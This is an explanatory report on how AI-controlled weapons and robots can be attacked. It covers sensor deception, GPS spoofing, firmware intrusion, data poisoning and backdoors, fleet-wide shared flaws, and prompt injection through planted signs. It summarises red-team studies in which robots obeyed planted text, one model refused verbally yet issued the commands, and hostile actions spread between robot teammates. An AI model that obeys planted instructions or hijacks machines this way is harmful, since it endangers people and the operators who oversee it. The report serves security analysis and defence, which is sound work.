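# Hacking AI systems that control weapons and military infrastructure

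## Where can an attacker get into an AI-controlled weapon?

Software now does much of the flying, steering and aiming of military machines. Some of it is conventional code, and some is artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a model that has learned its behaviour from examples, such as a network that picks out vehicles in a camera picture. An enemy can attack such a weapon in two ways. The first is to break into the computers that run either kind of software. The second, which requires no break-in, is to give the learned model a picture, a signal or a sentence that makes it produce the wrong result. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US standards institute NIST, covers attacks on the learned model and leaves ordinary intrusion to older cybersecurity catalogues.

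Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is. With a supervised weapon, the operator can watch an engagement and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, and this category includes "fire and forget" missiles that guide themselves after launch. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes how people routinely confuse the categories.

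In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new text should also cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Whether or not the Pentagon includes it, that software is part of the weapon's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can send something to a system or change it.

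### How much the machine decides

Most unmanned machines at the front in 2026 are remotely controlled by a person who flies or drives them over a radio or satellite link, finds the target and fires. If electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts this link, which CSIS calls a tether, most of these machines fall out of the sky or drift off course. One strike by a small drone with a live video feed can occupy three to six people. Ground robots also need human operators. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions for Ukraine in the first three months of 2026, and notes that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

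A preprogrammed drone follows a stored route to stored coordinates without an operator and makes no choice when it arrives. Cutting its link has little effect, but feeding it a false position can send it somewhere else.

With last-stage target lock, the pilot selects a target while the video still works, and the drone tracks it and flies at it even after interference breaks the connection. The Kyiv Independent compares the software to the focus tracking in a decent digital camera. The lock can fail without enemy interference, and an attacker would want to cause the same failure deliberately. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute into a pile of debris.

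With full target selection, no person picks the target. Sources disagree about how far anyone has got with this. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says Russia has likely used such a drone, the V2U, in combat, while *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. They may differ partly because *Defining Autonomy* includes planning the route and choosing how to strike in "end-to-end". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports an unconfirmed claim that drones tested by Ukrainian forces around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

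AI in weapons routinely recognises targets, tracks them and helps with navigation, but it does not usually run a whole mission, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-enabled systems already deployed by 2024: loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it), an Estonian ground vehicle, a US fleet of crewless ships, and targeting software such as the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender. The paper adds that a single loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. So an attacker who knows the model of drone does not necessarily know which mode it is in at that moment.

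### Around the loop of one drone

Consider a small drone that scouts an area and can strike what it finds. It runs a control loop, the repeated cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the loop for robots of this general kind as

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

An AI system that controls a machine estimates the state of the world from the user's task, stored context and raw observations. It uses that estimate to reason internally, make a plan and produce an executable action. The action changes the state of the machine and then its surroundings, which the sensors observe on the next pass. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first point in this chain that the attacker corrupts. They record how the attack works separately, which is useful because the same technique can enter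 at several points.

**Sensors and recognition model.** The recognition model identifies objects in the camera's pictures. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model misread it. For instance, a patch on a vehicle's roof can make the model miss the vehicle, and the attacker needs no access to the weapon's computers. The pattern has to work despite changes in angle, distance, light and motion, which is difficult, and Liu and colleagues find that real-world testing lags behind digital testing. But a small error can grow, because a misread picture changes the drone's movement, which changes the camera's view and may make the next misreading worse.

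**Satellite navigation.** Jamming covers the satellite signal with noise, so the drone loses its position. Spoofing sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real, so the drone computes a wrong position without raising an alarm. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) explains that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a stronger false signal can displace the true one. A spoofer can steer an aircraft into hostile territory for capture. Small drones have particular trouble detecting spoofing because they usually lack spare sensors for a cross-check, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes how Ukrainian firms have responded with inertial sensors, ground triangulation and camera navigation.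 Navigating by camera removes the need for satellites but makes the drone more reliant on what its camera sees.

The **planner** is software that uses the drone's position and surroundings to choose its next action, such as searching a field, following a truck or returning home. If the planner runs on fixed rules, an attacker works through its inputs. With a forged location for the target or the drone itself, the planner can follow its rules correctly and still choose the wrong action. If a language model does the planning, an attacker can also use words to manipulate it.

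The **flight controller** is a small onboard computer that converts the plan into motor speeds. It runs firmware, the basic software built into a device, and attacking it is ordinary software intrusion. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) identifies two weaknesses. One is updates without a digital signature to prove their origin, which let an attacker install malicious code. The other is flight settings or security keys stored in unprotected memory. Anyone who rewrites the firmware can take complete control, however good the recognition model is.

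An attacker can target the radio link, the ground station or the software that coordinates many units. Jamming can break the connection between a drone and its controller. Forged commands are harder to send, at least where the link checks who sent them, but they let the attacker control the drone. An intruder in the ground station's computer can do whatever the operator is authorized to do. The coordinating software can draw on many sources. According to CSIS, Ukraine's Delta system takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. False data could in principle enter through any of these feeds.

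**Updates and training pipeline.** An attacker can interfere long before a drone flies, when developers collect and label pictures, train the model and ship it. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the finished model behaves. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an attacker who plants a backdoor this way must act twice, first by tampering with the training data and later by showing the trigger in the field. The trigger must also be rare in normal use, so a model with a backdoor can pass its ordinary tests. Attackers can also tamper with hardware at this stage, during manufacture or shipping.

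*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, marks eight entry points between the sensor and the deployed model. An enemy could arrange the scenery that cameras record for training, interfere with a sensor, corrupt its data feed, enter the database, alter the model itself, degrade the data feed to the deployed model, probe the model to extract information, or show it an adversarial patch or backdoor trigger. Some of these attacks require a presence on the battlefield, but an enemy could carry out others years earlier from another continent.

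Researchers have studied attacks on some parts of the loop much more than others. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve sensors and perception, and 29 involve the interface that turns decisions into actions (a study can count under both). Only four involve the machine's estimate of the world, and only two involve its stored context or memory. Liu and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of danger.

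### A model that labels and a model that plans in words

A narrow recognition model takes a picture and returns labels, usually with positions and confidence scores. It can't be given orders, and it fails by mislabeling objects, such as marking a tractor as a tank. Any harm depends on what the rest of the system does with the label.

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, which other software can turn into actions. It too can misread an image, but it can also fail after reading everything correctly. For example, it may correctly read a sentence on a wall and then treat it as an instruction. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to authority rather than perception, because nothing in the system stopped part of the scene from acting as a command. Improving the model's perception would not fix this.

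Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an AI model reads so that the model treats them as orders. It works because such systems combine the designer's instructions and outside material into one input. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user gets the model to break its rules through the normal channel. Researchers have already used planted text to redirect robots and drones in experiments.

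Planning in words creates another weakness, even without an attacker. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plan can make sense as language and still be dangerous, because language leaves out force, friction and timing. A check that looks only for forbidden words will miss this danger.

Physical constraints also make attacks harder. For a hostile instruction to do harm, the model has to accept it, the planner has to produce a workable plan, and the machine has to be able to carry that plan out. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that studies overstate the danger when they count every failure to refuse as a successful attack. The systems built on language models in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list, Defense Llama and China's ChatBIT, are command software at the demonstration stage, not drones. For the target-lock drones now at the front, misreading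 sensor data is a more immediate concern than hostile instructions.

### Aims and access

An attacker may want to deny use of a system, deceive it, hijack it or steal from it. Denial means stopping the system or making it useless without taking it over. Deception gives the system false information, so that it makes mistakes while working normally. Hijacking makes it pursue the attacker's goal. Theft means taking the model, its training data or the secrets it handles. Vassilev and colleagues use a related scheme of availability, integrity and privacy, in which "integrity" covers both deception and hijacking. For weapons it seems worth keeping those two separate, because a hijacked drone may attack the side that launched it, which is worse than failing to notice a tank.

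An attacker's access matters as much as their aim. Access through the camera is the easiest to get, because anyone in the scene has it. Access by radio requires a transmitter that is close enough or strong enough. Network access means a route into the ground station, the command software or the update server, and supply-chain access means the ability to alter parts, code or data before delivery.

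Capturing a machine can give an attacker more knowledge of its AI model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and watch the results, while in a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Someone who recovers a readable model from a wreck falls between the two, with the model and its parameters but not the training data. Capture also lets an attacker steal the model directly. Model theft, also called model extraction, otherwise relies on sending many queries to a working system and reconstructing the model from its answers.

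| Part of the drone | What the attacker touches | Attack | Access | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, recognition model | Objects in view | Adversarial example | View of the camera | Deceive |
| Satellite navigation | Position signal | Jamming, spoofing | Radio range | Deny, deceive, hijack |
| Rule-based planner | Position and target data | Forged data | Network, radio range | Deceive |
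| Language-model planner | Text in scenes or messages | Prompt injection | View of the camera, network | Hijack |
| Flight controller | Firmware, settings | Software intrusion | Network, supply chain, captured machine | Hijack, deny |
| Radio link | Commands, video | Jamming, forged commands | Radio range | Deny, hijack |
| Ground station | Operator's computer | Software intrusion | Network | Hijack, steal |
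| Training and updates | Data, model files | Data poisoning, backdoor | Supply chain, network | Deceive, hijack |
| Stored model | Parameters, answers | Model theft | Captured machine, repeated queries | Steal |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Jamming happens daily in the war in Ukraine. But DARPA's *SABER* programme page states that most tests of attacks on learned models took place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, that nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and that the risk to fielded systems "remain[s] largely unknown".

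DARPA set up the programme to find out, using a red team of friendly testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The exercise that Bastian outlined for a small drone combines several rows of the table. The drone's developers add AI so that it can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after electronic warfare has cut off its human operator. The red team first cuts off the operator electronically, then manipulates the sensor data to try to redirect the software that has taken over.

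## Why does efficient AI control attract attackers?

An attacker who breaks into a remotely piloted drone gains at most that drone. If a single operator directs a thousand drones that all run the same program, a break-in that takes about as much work could give the attacker the whole fleet. Armed forces want such fleets because sharing one operator and one program makes them cheap to run, but this sharing also makes a break-in more valuable.

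*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made parts of this argument about personal computers, nearly all of which ran Microsoft Windows and so had the same weaknesses. Its publisher, a trade association, opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, but the technical reasoning applies to any dominant product. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets, though it was mainly about accidents and treated hacking as one cause of failure among several. Attacks can be worse than accidents because an attacker can choose the moment and look for the flaw that does the most harm.

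### What each saving gives an attacker

The argument has five premises: one operator commands many machines, the machines run identical software, they receive updates remotely, they follow general instructions, and nobody is in a position to notice a wrong order.

Putting many machines under one operator reduces the number of people needed and makes large fleets affordable. Gassler and Trinque (2026), testifying for the US Navy before a Senate subcommittee, described uncrewed vessels as cheaper than crewed ships, quick to field and able to take more risk. But an attacker who takes over the control station can send commands that every machine accepts as valid. Geer and colleagues thought that a computer attack could threaten a whole society only if it hit something unique and indispensable or cascaded from one machine to the next. A station that runs a large fleet is a small-scale version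 of the indispensable target. They added that defenders can identify such targets and concentrate protection on them, so centralized control matters less as a weakness where the station is well guarded.

An armed force that uses identical software throughout has one program to test and one system to teach. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, favours investment in technologies that serve many kinds of naval robot over a separate effort for each vessel. Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005) concedes that uniformity also helps security by making risk management consistent. The drawback is that every copy of a system has the same flaws, so discovering one flaw exposes them all. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because each computer they reached was likely to resemble the last. Geer and colleagues point out that redundancy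 protects against random faults, but extra computers with the same weakness are no use if an attack can reach them all.

Remote updates let engineers respond to a new kind of jamming or close a security hole without recalling the fleet. GAO wants the Navy to copy commercial firms that revise their products continually. But the update channel can replace the software on every machine, so someone who controls the update server and can produce valid updates may not need to find a flaw in the drones themselves. Remote connections are a risk even without a corrupted update. Scharre recalls that in 2015 two hackers showed they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of cars on the road.

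An AI system that follows general instructions spares its operator from programming each movement. A person can ask it to search a harbour and let it choose the route. To hijack an older system, an attacker would have to learn the command format and work out the steps. A language-model planner does both for whoever gives it instructions. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026), the attackers knew nothing about the robots' internal prompts and wrote in ordinary language, and the software turned their words into commands that the simulated robots could execute.

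The last premise is that no person checks the order. Leaving people out lets a weapon react faster and keep working when the enemy cuts its communications link, but it also removes a kind of common sense. In Scharre's examples, a soldier would probably question a radio order to attack friendly forces, or target coordinates that turn out to be the soldier's own base. In 1999, the crew of a US F-15E was steering a bomb towards coordinates in Serbia where headquarters expected a radar. Seconds before impact, the crew saw what looked like a church and diverted the bomb into an empty field. No hacker was involved, but a crew might catch forged coordinates in the same way.

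People also make different mistakes from one another. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all go wrong in exactly the same way, but identical weapons could.

The resulting harm depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, the damage a weapon can do before a person can correct it. Scharre compares several radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same seeker. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so a faulty seeker has little time and space to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one target. A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no need for approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. For a whole fleet, Scharre adds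 up the damage potential of every weapon of that type in operation at once.

When one operator supervises many machines, the result can be nearly the same as having no operator. If each of 50 drones asked once every ten minutes for permission to strike, the operator would have an average of 12 seconds per request, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to notice that something is wrong.

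### Average losses and worst cases

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 drones illustrates the effect of a shared flaw. Each drone has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the enemy finds and uses. If these flaws are independent, the fleet loses about 10 drones on average, and it would lose more than 20 less than once in 500 trials.

Now suppose that all 1,000 drones run the same software, and that the enemy has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it. The expected loss is still 10 drones (1% of 1,000), but the fleet has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all of them.

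| Illustrative fleet of 1,000 drones | Average loss | Chance of losing 250 or more | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws in each drone | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Four independent designs, 250 drones each | 10 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One design with a shared flaw | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Real fleets fall somewhere between full independence and full uniformity. If each of N drones has a probability p of loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two losses, the variance of the total is

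N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation in this example rises from about 3 drones with no correlation to about 100 with perfect correlation. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, so drones that share only some parts can still carry much of the risk.

An attacker looks at the same fleet differently, because an exploit (a working method of using a flaw) costs money to develop. Suppose that it costs $2 million and that each drone costs $20,000. Destroying 100 drones costs the defender exactly what the exploit cost the attacker, so the attack pays only above 100 machines. Against 1,000 drones it destroys $20 million worth, ten times the outlay. More generally, the break-even fleet size is

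C ÷ (q × v)

where C is the cost of the exploit, v is the value of one machine and q is the share of the fleet that the attacker expects to disable. If the attacker expects to disable only half the fleet, the break-even size doubles to 200.

A successful attack is probably worth more than the price of replacing the machines. An army that loses its drones on the morning of an offensive loses their use in the battle as well as the money it spent on them, and an attacker who hijacks the drones could turn them against their owner. Geer and colleagues observed that people who seize other people's computers do not have to invest in computers of their own. Similarly, an attacker who hijacked a fleet would not have to buy one, as long as they could keep control of it.

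### One compromised machine in a group

Drones that work together share sensor data and coordinate their actions. An attacker who controls one of them can therefore influence the rest without breaking into them.

Plain averaging offers almost no protection against false reports. If four drones report that a convoy has travelled 10 km along a road and a fifth, compromised drone reports 60 km, the group will act on an average of 20 km. A larger group doesn't solve the problem, because one false report can move the average of n reports by any distance if it is wrong by n times that distance. The median, or middle value, would stay at 10 km, and a minority of false reports cannot push it outside the range of the honest ones.

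A compromised machine can also tell different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), described the difficulty as one of generals camped around a city, who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. They proved that with unsigned messages the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. In a group of n members, f of which may lie, this means that

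n ≥ 3f + 1

Three generals are too few to cope with even one traitor, as lecture notes from Imperial College London show. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which because the messages are the same in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, so two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

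A commander and three lieutenants can still agree if one of the four is a traitor. The lieutenants tell one another what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each still have two honest copies of the order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same set of conflicting orders and reach the same decision. In general, a group needs more than three times as many members as traitors, so it takes 31 members to withstand 10 traitors, and a group of 1,000 can withstand 333.

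The guarantee is only that honest drones will agree. If an attacker has hijacked the control station, a thousand honest drones can agree on a hostile order. Unforgeable signatures remove the requirement that more than two-thirds of the drones be honest, but a compromised drone with a valid key can still sign a false report of what its camera saw.

A shared flaw defeats any threshold of this kind. The formula assumes that an attacker controls no more than f members, which is reasonable if each one takes a separate effort to break. But if all n members run the same software and the attacker can reach them, the method that worked on one will probably work on the rest, giving the attacker control of the whole group. Using different designs restores the protection only if each design makes up less than a third of the group. Three equal designs are therefore too few, but with four, an attacker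 who breaks one design controls only a quarter of the members, and the rest can still agree.

### Spread between robots that plan in words

Robots with language-model planners may also read a teammate's observations or messages and act on them, so text planted at one robot can change what another does. Nagaraja and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where up to three robots had to put food in a fridge. One language model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, chose the actions for all of them. The study had 252 runs, including five for each attack condition. In the team tests, the researchers gave one or more robots a false notice claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken. The notice was usually text that a camera might have read from a sign.

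With two robots, a notice given only to the first led the second to take at least one hostile action in each of the five runs. A notice given only to the second never affected the first. With three robots, a notice to the first affected each of its teammates in three of five runs, while a notice to the last affected neither teammate.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order of the prompt, which listed every robot's observations in a fixed sequence. They say planted text affects only the robots listed after it. This explanation may be incomplete, since the model received all the observations in a single call before writing the first action. Five runs per condition are also too few for precise rates. When the researchers repeated one condition, the rate fell from 100% to 60%.

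The way the model divided the work would make such an attack hard to trace. When only the first robot received the notice, the model assigned most of the hostile actions to the second, which averaged 2.0 per run against 0.6 for the first. The team also finished its real job in three of the five runs. A supervisor who checked only the fridge in those runs would have seen nothing wrong, and one who looked for the misbehaving robot would have examined the second robot rather than the one that received the notice.

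The researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. Hostile actions by the second robot fell from 60% of runs to none. But the robots still shared a memory, which the researchers exploited with a more carefully written text that presented the destruction as a way to protect the food. That text contaminated the shared memory in all five runs and led the second robot to act in one. These rates are an upper bound for this set-up, because the researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, and the system had no safety filters.

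If each robot in a team has its own model, the team avoids the shared prompt, but the robots still exchange messages. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology simulated such teams patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital and escorting hazardous cargo. The attacker could talk to only one robot. That robot directly triggered 320 of the 832 unsafe events recorded, and the other 512 (61.5%) came from messages that teammates forwarded. About one event in ten followed a chain of five or more steps. In the fastest condition, the attack compromised the whole team in an average of three rounds.

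A model's ability to refuse harmful requests did not predict how well a team of robots would resist attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a perfect score on the researchers' security test for a single robot, but in a team its spread score was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.69 of the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, a follow-up by largely the same group, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason. A robot may reject an unsafe request from an outsider but accept the same claim when it arrives as a teammate's status report. The researchers also tested whether it matters who talks to whom. In one task, six ground robots and three drones controlled by GPT-3.5-Turbo patrolled a warehouse, and an outsider could speak to one robot. The outsider triggered an average of 8.8 of nine possible unsafe actions when a central planner proposed a plan and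 the robots then discussed it among themselves, and 1.4 when all communication went through the planner. With the stronger GPT-4o, the averages were 6.2 and 1.8.

In the follow-up, teams with no planner had the highest average spread score, 0.895, compared with 0.344 for teams that communicated only through a planner. The two groups did different tasks, so this comparison is weaker than the one from the warehouse. Routing everything through a planner also makes the system depend on a single target again. The experiments assumed that the attacker could not compromise the planner directly, but an enemy would have a strong reason to try.

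All this evidence comes from simulations, mostly with older models. The target-lock drones now at the front, which do not plan in words, risk failing as a group because they share software and data.

### Objections

**Autonomy removes the radio link.** A drone that can finish its mission alone is much harder to stop by jamming, and forged commands don't work if it no longer receives any. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming could reasonably accept some new risks in return. But the drone's owner, like the Harpy's, can't recall it if something goes wrong. An attacker can also still work through the camera, false position signals or software loaded before launch. Autonomy probably reduces frequent small losses but adds a small chance of a very large one.

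The objection also reveals a tension in the original argument. One operator needs some kind of link to command many machines in flight, so a fleet cannot combine continuous central command with complete radio silence. The US Navy plans to keep people nearby. Gassler and Trinque told the senators that crewed ships would assure command and control of the uncrewed ones under the hardest combat conditions. Such a fleet is more exposed to radio attack than a fully autonomous one, but people may still be able to correct its errors.

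Crewed weapons also run on vulnerable software, and several can fail at once. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, although nobody had attacked them. The F-35 has more than 20 million lines of code. Rigorous testing can in some cases reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines, but a program of that size would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them of no use to an attacker.

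Crewed aircraft can also share a flaw, so replacing them with autonomous ones does not create the problem. The difference is that people can step in after the first errors. In the 2003 Iraq war, the people in the loop failed to stop US Patriot missile batteries from shooting down two friendly aircraft, but they regained control before the errors turned into a long series. This is why Scharre values humans as a fail-safe even when they make mistakes. That benefit shrinks if the operator is watching too many machines, or if an intruder has falsified what is on the screen.

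**An exploit can stop working after its first use.** The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An attack can reveal the flaw to the defender, who can then fix it across the fleet with remote updates. Jamming, by contrast, can work again the next day. If the defender contains the attack after it has disabled a tenth of the fleet, the break-even fleet size in the earlier example rises from 100 drones to 1,000.

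This discourages small or scattered attacks and gives an attacker a reason to save the exploit for an important day, then use it on as many machines as possible at once. An attack that takes effect everywhere within minutes leaves no time for a patch. The objection is strongest where only part of the fleet is switched on or within reach, and weakest where a single server can reach every machine.

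**Armed forces can mix different designs in their fleets.** Geer and colleagues recommended this remedy for computers. In the illustrative fleet of four designs, it cuts the chance of losing everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. It also makes a partial loss more likely, because the enemy might find a flaw in any of the four designs. That is a good trade for most armies, since a force that loses 250 drones can still fight.

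In the trade-press article *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg replied to Geer that any popular system will attract attackers. Geer partly agreed, saying that a world running only Linux would be just as bad. Variety would still make an attack more expensive, because an attacker who wants the whole fleet would need several exploits. If $20 million worth of drones were split among four designs and each exploit cost $2 million, breaking all four would cost $8 million. The attack would still pay, but the return would fall from ten times the outlay to two and a half. Making each design's share of the fleet worth less than a $2 million exploit would take more than ten designs, each with its own training, spare parts and testing.

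Different airframes may also contain the same flight controller, satellite receiver or recognition model, or take orders from the same coordinating software. If a fleet's four kinds of drone all use the same flight controller, an attacker who can break that controller can attack all four in the same way.

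## Can planted words take over a robot or drone?

Researchers have used planted words to redirect a small robotic car, simulated drones and the planning software for robot arms. In each experiment, a model that could read text also chose the machine's next action. Most drones at the front in 2026 carry no such model, but the Pentagon is offering prize money for software that turns a commander's plain language into orders for a fleet.

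### How a model mistakes a sign for an order

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a vision-language model as a function:

y = f(p, I) = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here p is the text prompt, which contains the machine's instructions and task, I is the camera image, and y is the answer. One part of the model, f_t, converts the prompt into numbers, and another, f_v, does the same for the image. The language model f_l combines both sets of numbers in a shared space to produce the answer.

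This formula does not mark p as orders to follow and I as a scene to observe, so a word on a wall can influence the answer in the same way as a word in the orders. Developers can train a model to give its instructions more weight, but this is only a learned tendency and can fail.

A model that ignored all written words would be much less useful. A driverless car has to respond to road signs, and sometimes to a worker holding up a board beside a hole in the road, so the model has to judge which words apply to it.

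Burbano and colleagues say that simpler recognition networks can't be attacked this way. The weakness comes from a model's general ability to read and reason, which is also why engineers want such models in robots.

### Earlier attacks used jailbreaks

Much of the earlier work on language-controlled robots concerned jailbreaks. In 2024, Robey and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, a program that automated the search for requests that would make a model break its rules. It worked on both simulated and real robots. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) gives RoboPAIR's success rate as 100%, but adds that the tests used samples of five and sent the prompts directly to the model, which a stranger holding a sign could not do.

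Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that many chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot doesn't have. But in the BadRobot experiments, which their survey covers, a model could refuse a request verbally and still issue the commands to carry it out. The survey also points out that harm depends on the surroundings, since "move forward" is safe in an open field but catastrophic at the edge of a cliff.

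### Signs that redirected drones and a car

Burbano and colleagues, funded in part by the US Air Force's research office, tested planted signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM chose an action, such as braking for pedestrians, based on street photographs. In the third, a system called CloudTrack searched from the air for an object the operator had described, in this case a police car. A detector picked out cars, and a vision-language model decided whether any of them matched. The images for both drone tasks came from simulators.

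The attacker had black-box access to the model and knew the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but could not touch the machine or enter its network.

Holding up a plain sign often failed. In two examples, DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly stopped while pedestrians were crossing, despite a sign with an instruction to go. When the researchers slightly changed one sign's colours but kept its wording, the system chose to proceed.

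They used a program to search for signs that worked across many views of a scene, because an attacker can't know exactly which picture the camera will take. Wording mattered more than appearance, but appearance could still determine whether an attack succeeded. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the program's candidate wordings succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours, compared with 72.8% for the fully tuned sign. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the team does not yet fully understand why appearance has this effect.

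The paper's introduction gives top success rates of 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for drone landing. Its detailed results give 92.0% and 92.5% for tracking with the two models tested, and the university's account gives 68.1% for landing. Given these discrepancies, small differences between the rates mean little.

The next table gives the results of a harder test. Its first three rows cover pictures that the search program had not used. The "no sign" columns show how often the model chose what the attacker wanted when there was no sign in the picture.

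| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real robotic car, sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robotic car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, an open model that can run on a robot's own hardware, often made the dangerous choice even when there was no planted sign. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of dangerous choices by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to redirect with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, making a model better at reading will make this attack easier unless its judgement improves too.

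For the real car, the researchers parked a second small vehicle in its path and put a printed sign on or near that vehicle. An attack succeeded if the model, given images from the car's camera, instructed the car to proceed. The paper's headline success rate of at least 87% applies only to GPT-4o. One of GPT-4o's explanations identified a risk of collision if the car moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

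A moving drone sees a scene from many angles before it acts, so results from separate pictures might not hold for it. The team tested this in a flight simulator with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it chose that roof in 92% of runs, even though its height, its angle and the lighting kept changing.

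That sign contained a false claim that the roof was safe, not a command. The tracking attack likewise put a police department's name on a civilian car. A filter that looks for commands would probably let both through, because the words resemble information the model needs for its job.

### Plain notes and robot arms

An attacker may not need an optimised sign. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put ordinary printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the table and asked three models to plan the arm's next move, but the arm did not carry out the plans.

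The study tested 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the operator's order. Each combination was repeated ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused the errors the attackers wanted.

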